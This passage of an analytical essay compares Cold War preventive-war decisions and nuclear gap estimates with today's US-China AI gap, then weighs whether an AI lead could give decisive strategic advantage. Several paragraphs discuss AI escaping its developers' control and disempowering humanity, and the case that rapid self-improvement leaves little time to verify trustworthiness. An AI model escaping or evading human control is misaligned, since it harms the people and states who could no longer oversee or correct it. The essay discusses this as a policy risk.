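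In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to force China to sign a test ban, from propaganda and blockade to sabotage, air attack and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But their acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, called overt force unrealistic. China might not keep an agreement signed under duress, which is another form of the commitment problem. China might also retaliate, although Soviet cooperation could make it more likely to give in. In July, Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman raised the subject with Khrushchev, who replied that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained.

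Kennedy's advisers then discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. Kennedy asked whether the Chinese would shoot down aircraft carrying 300 to 500 men to a site as distant as Baotou. He wanted to avoid another Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing, but it required so many flights that they also suggested studying a nuclear attack.

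Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, challenged the idea behind this work in an October 1963 study, arguing that China's bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. Because the United States could strike China but China could not strike the United States, he thought China was very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless it was under serious attack. He recognised the bomb's "direct military value" to China as a deterrent, according to the National Security Archive. But he concluded that "present policies require no change", as The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) reports. Jaeger and Weiner were more worried, and warned in their 1963 study, *Military Aspects of a Study of the Implications of a Communist Chinese Nuclear Capability*, that a Chinese bomb could create political pressure on the United States to limit its response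 in a confrontation.

Kennedy and Johnson disagreed about how much China's bomb would reduce American bargaining power. If the loss would be small, even an attack with few drawbacks was not worthwhile.

Johnson also doubted that an attack would be low-risk or have a lasting effect. In April 1964 he concluded that it could remove an incentive for India and Japan to build their own bombs, but that the United States might not know all the targets and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. An attack would "buy some time", perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt its programme underground and behind stronger air defences.

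On 15 September 1964, with a Chinese test apparently near, President Johnson's senior advisers decided it was better to let the test happen than to attack without provocation. They still wanted to ask Moscow about joint action, and the president agreed, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador showed no interest. Burr and Richelson think this refusal effectively settled the matter, so the title of The Diplomat's article overstates the influence of Robert Johnson's study. The president was also campaigning for election as the candidate of peace, and he wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam.

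China tested its bomb on 16 October and declared that it would never use nuclear weapons first. Its caution over the following decades supports Johnson's forecast that it would not use the bomb as cover for major aggression. But China's ambush of Soviet troops in 1969 shows that it was still willing to take risks.

### Attacking what nobody can see

American intelligence about China's programme was poor. Analysts assumed that the first bomb would use plutonium, and mistook a plant at Baotou for a reactor that produced it. They estimated that the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou had room for about 1,800 compressor stages, when a bomb would require 4,000. The Lanzhou plant was in fact only months away from making enough uranium for a weapon, and a successful raid on Baotou would have left it standing. In late August 1964 the CIA still expected no test before the end of the year.

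Debs and Monteiro (2014) explain in *Known Unknowns* how such uncertainty can also cause war. They argue that economic growth rarely shifts power fast enough to justify preventive war, and that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments such as a nuclear programme. If a state can see its rival's investment, the threat of attack deters the rival from investing, and peace prevails. If the investment is hard to detect, the rival may try to finish a weapon in secret. The state knows this and may attack without firm evidence that a programme exists.

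Suppose a government would lose 10 units of welfare by attacking a rival and 40 if the rival built a bomb. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance that the rival is building a bomb is above 25 percent. If better weapons halve the loss from attacking, the threshold falls to 12.5 percent, so the government will act on weaker evidence and more often attack a country that has no programme. Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear programme.

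In China's case, Washington knew that the programme existed but was unsure where its important parts were and how far they had advanced. Not knowing where to strike discourages an attack because it is more likely to fail, whereas doubt about whether a rival is building a weapon can encourage one.

### When a closing window leads to war

A declining state has reason to start a preventive war only if it expects to lose a lot of power compared with the damage the war would do. The United States could expect a large loss of power from the Soviet bomb, but it would probably have lost western Europe in a war in 1950. China was too weak to do much damage to the United States, but Johnson estimated that its bomb would change little.

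The attack must also stop the rival's growth for long enough to justify it. In 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in a single raid, and Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not retaliate effectively. Iraq had one obvious target and little ability to retaliate, whereas China had several sites deep inside its territory. Yet Iraq then pursued enriched uranium in secret, the kind of response Robert Johnson had expected from China.

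The government must recognise its opportunity in time, which Washington failed to do in 1949, and must think that living with a stronger rival would be worse than war. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) notes that in Fearon's and Powell's models the rising state wants peace because its position is improving. A declining state that expects its rival to be patient for many years has time to build alliances and stronger deterrent forces instead of attacking. The United States did roughly this with both the Soviet Union and China. But rising states are not reliably peaceful, since Germany and Japan went to war while they were rising.

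Even a government that rejects an unprovoked attack may attack if another conflict gives it a reason. In September 1964, American officials allowed for strikes on China's nuclear sites if the two countries were already fighting. That November, McNamara told the Joint Chiefs that China's nuclear capability was a greater long-term threat than North Vietnam, and that China's nuclear sites would be worth attacking if the United States began heavy bombing of the North. President Johnson escalated the war in 1965 but avoided steps that might bring China into it.

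## What an AI capability gap is, and whether parity can be counted

American intelligence agencies were slow to foresee the first Soviet and Chinese bombs, but they overestimated the Soviet missile force. After the launch of Sputnik in 1957, analysts thought that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on this "missile gap". The United States was in fact ahead. By September 1961 satellite photographs had led the agencies to cut their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers.

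Satellites made missiles easier to count but did not settle who was ahead. SALT I froze the number of launchers (silos and submarine tubes) at about 1,700 for the United States and about 2,350 for the Soviet Union. The United States accepted the lower number because it led in bombers, which SALT I did not cover, and because it was putting several warheads on each missile. Senator Henry Jackson thought the inequality dangerous, and Congress called for equal limits in any later treaty. SALT II, signed in 1979, set equal limits on launchers. Its critics, including Nitze, then objected that Soviet missiles had more throw-weight, meaning that they could lift heavier payloads. The largest could carry about seven times as much as the American Minuteman III, which left room for more warheads. At the time, however, the Pentagon counted nearly twice as many American strategic warheads as Soviet ones.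 The United States was therefore ahead in warheads, level under the treaty limits and behind in throw-weight.

Nuclear arms negotiators had physical objects to count, but nobody could photograph the warheads inside a missile. They agreed that if a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type would count as having several. AI models are software, so it is less obvious what a government should count.

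### Four different gaps

The AI gap between the United States and China usually means the distance between the best models that companies in each country have released. Companies also have newer models that only their own staff use, and the gap between those may be larger or smaller. A third gap is in computing power, the stock of specialised chips used to train and run models. A country may also lead or lag in how much its firms and armed forces use AI.

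In 2026 China was close behind the United States in model quality and far behind in computing power. Axios's *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a model the Beijing company Moonshot announced in July, had "all but erased" the American lead. But the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Use is harder to measure. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase among the American companies that have adopted Chinese models. Polsia, a start-up in San Francisco, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by switching to one. Yet China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the revenue of the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Military use, which a rival has most reason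 to fear, is the hardest to observe from outside.

The gap between unreleased models is nearly as hard to see. Anthropic's staff were using a model called Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April. On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), puts the two models at about the same level. Outsiders learned of Mythos Preview six weeks after Anthropic's staff had it, and a model of similar strength launched about two months after that. These intervals are approximate because the February version may have differed from the one announced in April.

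A comparison of public models probably understates the American lead. Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run them. The American government can test these models on its own machines, but Beijing cannot do this with the leading American models. American companies also affect the measured gap by choosing when to release. If they all held back their next models for three months, China would seem to catch up, even though the companies' internal models would be no worse.

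### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores on many tests into one index. It uses the index to estimate the American lead over China and the lead of closed models, whose weights are private, over open ones. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and reported on another Chinese model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute compared only hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch made a similar comparison in October, which it lists in *Open-weight models*.

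| Published | Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to late 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American public models | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 overall, 4 on hacking |
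| July 2026 | UK AISI | Two Chinese open models and closed models, on hacking | 4 to 7 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models, on two indexes | About 1.5 and about 5 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, on hacking | 6 to 7 |

Epoch's four-month figure measures how far open models trail closed ones, not how far Chinese models trail American ones. The two comparisons overlap, since most leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. But OpenAI, Google and Meta have published open models too, and the Chinese company Alibaba keeps some of its best ones closed. Epoch found that open models trailed closed ones by three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025, while Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months over nearly the same period.

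Some of that difference comes from the method. In the open-to-closed comparison, Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one when their scores are not clearly different statistically, which gives a lag of four months. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. A third method divides the average score gap, 8 points, by the best models' rate of improvement, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year. That gives about seven months. The same index also gives a rough American-Chinese gap for spring 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released that April, scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5), so it was five to eight months behind.

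The measured gap depends more on the choice of tests than on the arithmetic. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind, while CAISI found it eight months behind. CAISI estimates each model's ability from the tasks it solves. A model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty, and each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

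Most of the difference appeared on tests that developers could not have trained for. On a public set of graduate science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent and V4 Pro 90. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 78 and 44. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, likewise concluded that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

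CAISI is not a neutral evaluator, however. It tests Chinese models because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan tells it to, and the private programming test is its own. It did commit to its tests before seeing the results. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, objects that both CAISI and Epoch test coding with a simple standard set-up, without the software tools that developers train their models to use. UK AISI thinks its own set-up slightly underestimates open models. These objections may shorten the estimated lag by some months, but they do not explain how DeepSeek's two months became eight.

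Estimates of the gap varied most for Kimi K3. On Artificial Analysis's index, which gives 58 percent of its weight to short coding problems and agentic tasks, scaling01 put K3 about a month and a half behind. On an approximation of Epoch's index, it was about five months behind. Moonshot had published 35 results, and K3 beat Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, but none tested hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had K3 attack a simulated corporate network. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

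Later claims differ on whether the gap is narrowing or widening. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. Such a percentage can shrink simply because both countries' models are close to full marks, as on the science questions, so it cannot be converted into months. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) suggested that China's lag might grow to as much as nine months, citing American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the output of a stronger one.

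### Why a model is unlike a warhead

An AI developer can gain more by following a rival than a nuclear state could. Soviet spies obtained details of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and make the plutonium. Chinese AI developers can distil American models, reuse methods that American companies have shown to work, buy similar training data more cheaply, and read published research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. The longer figure is a guess about a situation that nobody has observed, but it is plausible that the gap would be wider.

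Copying also helps to explain why 16 times the computing power has not produced a longer lead. Each step up in capability requires several times more computing power than the last. If a year of progress required four times as much, a country with a sixteenth of the chips would be about two years behind if it had to discover everything for itself. This estimate is crude, because no country puts all its chips into one model, but it shows why counting chips, the closest thing AI has to counting missiles, is a poor guide to the gap between models.

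AI also advances in small steps, whereas the Soviet Union became a nuclear power on a particular day in August 1949, when it first tested a bomb. There is no AI test after which both governments would agree that a state has acquired an equivalent weapon.

Two critics of the nuclear analogy focus on who builds AI and what it is for. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published on the website War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) grants that the analogy draws attention to how much power one person can hold. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a dangerous model. But the harm from a model comes later, when other people use it. Gibbons quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay arguing that the nuclear world has no equivalent to the public release of a general and improvable capability. A company can therefore narrow the gap between competing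 states for commercial reasons. Nobody could recall the model, because copies of published weights remain wherever people have downloaded them.

Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, has published what appears to be a Russian translation of the same essay. The essay argues that nuclear material is much easier to track than the components of AI, and that states have always controlled nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are developing AI faster than governments can regulate it. Nuclear technology also has fairly few uses, while AI is spreading through almost the whole economy. The essay also argues that people who want to copy the nuclear order exaggerate its success. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs because of the cost, and the superpowers survived the Cuban missile crisis partly by luck. This criticism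 applies to proposals to stabilise the AI race through Cold War arms control and mutual vulnerability.

These criticisms count strongly against any plan to limit AI by treaty as SALT limited launchers, and they weaken any deterrence scheme that requires each state to see what the other has. They count much less against the idea that a lead can frighten a rival, because a government can be frightened by a gap it has measured badly. Kennedy, for example, sped up the American missile programmes in early 1961, before the new estimate showed that the United States was ahead.

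### What a few months are worth

When AI progress speeds up, a laggard that stays the same number of months behind falls further behind in capability. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. At 14 points a year, a seven-month lag is about 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At half that speed, it would be about 4 points.

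Another common measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. For software work, this length has been doubling roughly every four months. If the leader's best model can do 16-hour tasks, a model six months behind can do tasks of about 5.7 hours, because six months is one and a half doublings. If the doubling time fell to two months, a model six months behind could do only two-hour tasks.

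The figures so far measure how long ago the leader was as good as the laggard is now. A government that fears its rival may care more about how long it will take to reach the rival's present level. The two measures are equal if both countries improve at the same steady speed, but they differ if the leader has just made a jump or the laggard is slower. Looking backward, scaling01 estimated a gap of about five months for Kimi K3. Looking forward, scaling01 expected Chinese models to reach the level of Mythos Preview about 11 months after its launch, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months.

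A difference of a few months can also matter a great deal for a particular ability. In the British and American tests, the strongest American models worked out how to run their own code on a target, the most serious kind of break-in, in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. A defender with access to the American models would have had some months to repair weaknesses before an open model could exploit them too.

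Officials and executives rarely say how large a lead would be enough. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China, and should make that lead as large as possible. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, has said that because the United States is only six to nine months ahead, "every month counts". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. McNamara could say that 400 warheads were enough because he could estimate what they would destroy, but nobody has a comparable estimate for a lead of some number of months in AI. Qian thinks the lead people want depends less on benchmarks than on how threatening China seems to them.

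## Decisive strategic advantage: a prize that nuclear superiority did not offer

A lead of a few months would matter far more if its holder could use it to end the competition permanently. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a lead in technology and other areas large enough for "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work. In *Against racing to AGI*, they point out that a race needs a finish line, and that it is hard to see what the finish line of this one could be except a decisive strategic advantage.

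### More than monopoly or primacy

The American nuclear monopoly gave Washington little control over Soviet conduct. Nuclear primacy offers more, but only to a state willing to start a war. After the war, that state would have to occupy its rival or watch it for signs of rearmament, a difficulty Eisenhower raised with his officers in 1954. A decisive strategic advantage would let its holder keep the rival from ever recovering.

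Being much stronger than an opponent is not enough for a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States failed to get the political outcome it wanted from far weaker opponents. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have violently resisted contact. The island is weaker evidence, as he partly admits, because no state has much reason to conquer it.

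Delaney's essay *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one. A state with a decisive advantage is almost certain to get its way, while a state with an overwhelming advantage can also do so with almost no harm to itself. A leading state that was sure to defeat its rival but might lose two cities would have only a decisive advantage, and might well leave the rival alone.

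Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, use the name "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI would win this prize. The belief depends on five claims:

- A small lead grows, because AI speeds up AI research.
- The rival cannot close the gap by theft, copying or its own work.
- The leader keeps control of its own AI.
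- The lead becomes usable military power before the rival responds.
- That power defeats nuclear retaliation.

If the five claims were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 33 percent. They are not independent, however, because very rapid progress would make it harder for the rival to catch up but also harder for the leader to keep control.

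### Does a small lead grow?

Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its AI systems completed 26 percent of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper whose authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argues that full automation could compress years of progress into months. Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced models. Because developers can run many copies of an AI system at once, full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, who would then help to build better AI systems.

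Whether it would do so depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine when progress would keep accelerating even if developers added no more staff or chips, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Suppose that making algorithms 1 percent more efficient raises the rate at which researchers, human and artificial, find further improvements by *E* percent. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies its growth rate by 2 to the power (*E* − 1). If *E* is 0.5, growth slows by 29 percent with each doubling, so the acceleration does not last. If *E* is 1.5, growth speeds up by 41 percent with each doubling.

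Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Using engineers' reports about their own work, they estimate that the gain per point has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. The feedback was therefore about three fifths as strong as self-sustaining acceleration would require, though it has been getting stronger. They describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and self-reports are a weak basis for it. Technical workers in one survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview gives a productivity multiple of roughly four.

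Other things could stop the loop. AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and they may lack the judgement to choose good experiments. AI might also become much better at speeding up its own training without improving as much at anything else, which would have little military use. Two economists who worked on the estimate wrote in a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that the evidence for any of these obstacles is not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In the autumn of 2026, the best available estimate was that a runaway had not begun, but nobody could be sure that it would not.

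Growth in the lead matters because a small lead would probably not be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of AI capability. Dominating a rival may take a gap such as level 30 against level 15, though advocates of a race seem to assume that at some level a one-level lead would be enough. Delaney also thinks that the size of the gap is what counts, and that a state could not win by crossing some threshold a week before its rival. If Chinese AI always stays nearly as good as American AI, Delaney thinks China is unlikely to lose its independence.

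A gap could widen quickly if AI sped up the leader's research. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and both states progress at the same steady speed. A year later, the lead is still six months. Now suppose AI makes the leader's research ten times as fast, while the laggard continues as before. Every month the leader gains ten months of ordinary progress and the laggard gains one, so after *t* months the lead is 6 + 9*t* months of ordinary progress.

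| Months since the leader's speed-up | Lead if both progress steadily | Lead if only the leader speeds up | Lead if the laggard speeds up after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 6 | 33 | 33 |
| 6 | 6 | 60 | 60 |
| 12 | 6 | 114 | 60 |

The last column accounts for the laggard's own progress. After six months of ordinary progress, the laggard reaches the level at which the leader automated its research, and it may be able to do the same. If it does, the gap stops growing at five years of ordinary progress. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, that is 70 points, nearly nine times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The leader therefore has an enormous advantage at any given moment, but the laggard, now also moving ten times as fast, will reach the leader's present level in only six months.

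The tenfold speedup is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If AI only doubled the speed of the leader's research, the lead after six months would be 12 months of ordinary progress instead of 60. A 12-month lead is within the range of measured gaps between American and Chinese models, none of which has given either country control over the other.

### Can the rival catch up?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the best-known advocate of the race, doubts that the United States would keep its lead as things stand. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI employee estimated that better algorithms might soon give American developers an advantage equivalent to a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times as large. But he thought Chinese spies could easily steal the algorithms, or the weights of an automated AI researcher, which China could use to start its own acceleration.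 He also noted that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, so it might be able to power larger data centres.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree about theft. They cite a five-level security scale whose highest level would protect a developer from the most determined attacks by a powerful state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and a few months of hurried work would not get them to level four. Followers can also copy the leader's models through distillation, without the growing amount of computing power needed to push the frontier forward.

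The strongest reply is that a stolen model still needs chips to run on. Suppose the laggard is 33 months behind when it steals the leader's weights, three months into the speed-up. The theft closes the gap that day. But if the laggard has a sixteenth of the leader's computing power, it can run only about a sixteenth as many automated researchers, and the leader will start to pull ahead again. Delaney gives the same reason why China might not keep up even with identical models. The laggard could steal the weights again, so the leader would have to keep them secure for the whole speed-up. AI may help secure the leader's systems, but it may help hackers just as much, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it is too early to tell which effect will be larger.

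In the short run, therefore, the claim that the rival cannot catch up is the weakest part of the case for a permanent lead. That claim becomes more plausible if the leader has far more chips, tightens its security early and withholds its best models from the public.

### Can the leader control what it has built?

A state has a decisive advantage only if its AI does what the state wants. Amadori and colleagues find that the dominance doctrine assumes this control, and that this assumption separates it from the belief that superintelligence would end in human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The two camps largely agree about how fast AI will develop and how powerful it could become. Delaney adds that a superintelligence that escaped American control could disempower both the United States and China, so China would be no better off than if the United States had won.

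Aschenbrenner answers that a lead makes control easier to achieve. Unlike a state two months ahead, a state two years ahead could stop for six months in the middle of the acceleration to test its systems, or move computing power from building stronger models to making existing ones safe. This is a good argument for preferring a long lead to a short one, but it does not show that a long lead would be long enough to achieve control.

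In the example above, if the leader pauses for six months, starting three months after its speed-up, the laggard automates its own research at month six and draws level at month nine, when the pause ends. A six-month calendar lead therefore allows a pause of at most six months before the laggard catches up, even if the laggard is years of ordinary progress behind when the pause begins.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the more serious objection. Developers who want a large lead must let the acceleration continue, which leaves them the least time to check whether each new system is trustworthy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise warns that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, might increase the risk that humans lose control. Acceleration therefore makes the argument's first claim more likely to be true but this one less likely.

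### From a lead to usable force

Aschenbrenner compares the effect of superintelligence to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had dug in, but an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in sensors, guided weapons and aircraft. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could have the same effect, or perhaps a few months if the acceleration were very fast.

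The coalition, however, fought with weapons it had already built, and it had months to ship them to the Gulf while Iraq waited. A state that made five years of AI progress in six months would not also gain five years of factory output. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier technologies with many uses and thought it rather unlikely that a state could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On that view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and robotics is progressing too slowly to speed up their manufacture much. In their paper, Hinton, Bengio and others similarly concede that breakthroughs may take time to matter because the supply chains have to be created, according to MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026).

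Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* accepts that AGI would bring military advantages but expects the benefits of being first to be smaller than people assume, because competition forces militaries to adapt in ways that deny easy victories even to a perfect intelligence. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offers a framework for how the United States or China might lose as well as gain geopolitical power as AGI develops.

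Hacking is the main exception, because it needs no factories. A sufficiently capable AI could find weaknesses in a rival's networks within days and use them at once. Aschenbrenner's claim that a few months could be decisive relies heavily on this possibility, along with small drone swarms and biological weapons. A cyberattack might paralyse much of a modern army for a while. To gain lasting control, the attacker would still have to hold territory or keep the victim's networks disabled as the victim tried to recover, which again takes time and material.

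Timing could also work against the leader. Delaney thinks an acceleration lasting months or years would probably give China time to notice and react, while a much faster one might take it by surprise. If the acceleration were too slow, the United States might never get far enough ahead. The leader needs an acceleration that is too fast for the rival to respond in time but slow enough for industry to build the weapons.

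### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

Unlike Iraq in 1991, Russia and China have nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would be decisive even against them. Better sensors could locate mobile missile launchers and the quietest submarines. Swarms of tiny drones could enter a rival's territory undetected and disable its nuclear forces, and robot-run factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that survived.

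Submarines are the hardest case for him. Finding one means picking a faint signal out of heavy noise, the sort of task AI does well. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that AI could combine weak traces, such as slight temperature changes and a submarine's wake. But software can only analyse signals that reach a sensor. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, observe that physics limits how far a submarine's engine noise carries through moving seawater. An ocean-wide sensor network would also take years to install and would be hard to hide from the submarines' owner.

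AI can also help the side that is hiding. According to the Modern War Institute's essay, unmanned vehicles could imitate the signature of a missile submarine to mislead its pursuers, and AI could insert false images into the satellite feeds used to search for mobile launchers. In Ukraine both armies already use large numbers of decoys that look like real equipment to cameras, radar and heat sensors. The essay predicts that the contest between hiding and finding will speed up, with leads that are short-lived and difficult to judge at the time. That uncertainty would hinder an attacker, who must know that it has found every submarine on the day it strikes, but the defender may also not know when its submarines have become visible.

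Hacking the weapons themselves looks difficult. Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear warheads rely on simple, old technology and are not connected to any network, though an attacker might be able to interfere with the systems that transmit launch orders. Delaney thinks governments can isolate those systems thoroughly. He also doubts that miniature drones could block every missile launcher at once, and expects such an attack would leave potentially dozens of warheads available for retaliation.

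Missile defence would have to stop the warheads that survived a first strike. Aschenbrenner's evidence that it could is Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 percent of some 300 drones and missiles. At that rate three get through, which a country can tolerate if they carry ordinary explosives. If a first strike destroyed 90 percent of a rival's 600 nuclear warheads, and the defence stopped each of the remaining 60 with a probability of 99 percent, the chance that none got through would be 0.99⁶⁰, or 55 percent. If the strike destroyed 99 percent, leaving six warheads, the chance would be 94 percent. Against Russia's 1,770 or so deployed warheads, a strike that destroyed 99 percent and the same defence would still leave about a one in six chance that at least one arrived.

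Such odds might tempt a government that thought its survival was at stake. But they depend on both systems working as well in their first real use as their designers calculated, and on the warheads failing independently. A single wrong assumption, about decoys for example, could let most of the 60 through. Superintelligence might produce better predictions, but a leader would have to trust them without having tested the whole attack.

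The rival would also act to protect itself. Goldstein and Salib write that a frightened nuclear state might give more officers the authority to launch, in case an attack killed its president, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone regularly stops it. It could even threaten to explode a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, a collapse of the climate that no missile defence could prevent. These measures would all make the state harder to disarm safely and an accidental war more likely.

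Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that the danger could arise before anyone was able to disarm a rival. If a government merely believes that AI has exposed its missiles, it has a reason to keep them ready to launch and to act on ambiguous warnings. Its radar operators, like the one in Schelling's example, would have to judge whether a mark on the screen was a seagull, but with less time and more reason to fear an attack.

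The argument that a disarming strike would fail is strong for the first year or two after superintelligence, when the leader would have excellent designs but few new weapons. It weakens if the leader stays ahead for a decade while its factories multiply, because no one can say what sensors or defences would then be possible. The argument is also much weaker for North Korea than for Russia, because North Korea's small arsenal may be vulnerable even without superintelligence.

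### What follows if retaliation survives

Goldstein and Salib argue that nuclear deterrence matters more than who wins the AGI race. If a laggard can still destroy the leader's cities after being attacked, the leader cannot rule it, however good the leader's AI is. Both states remain vulnerable to each other, and the leader has superiority in the sense that Kroenig and Glaser debated. The leader might get its way more often in disputes over third countries, where nuclear threats are hard to believe. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. They think an AI superpower might start more such conflicts because it would expect to win them. A defeated laggard would lose influence abroad but could still protect its own territory.

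If AI does defeat retaliation, the lagging state faces permanent subjection. Suppose it would have an even chance of winning a war today and no chance once its rival had a decisive advantage. By Powell's condition for preventive war, it does better to fight now if the war would destroy less than a third of what is at stake. A nuclear war would destroy more than that, but a limited attack on the rival's AI industry might destroy much less.

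The size of the prize also affects whether it makes sense to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two states that each get a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0, so each does better by racing, whatever the other does. They then lower the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the decisive advantage may never come. With these payoffs, a state whose rival holds back gains nothing by racing.

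But even with the new figures, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum avoid this problem by arguing that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race, so it cannot treat the rival's choice as fixed. That argument matters more than the table, because they chose the numbers only to rank the outcomes. Had they lowered the payoff for racing alone to 3.5 instead of 3, racing would again be the better choice whether or not the rival raced.

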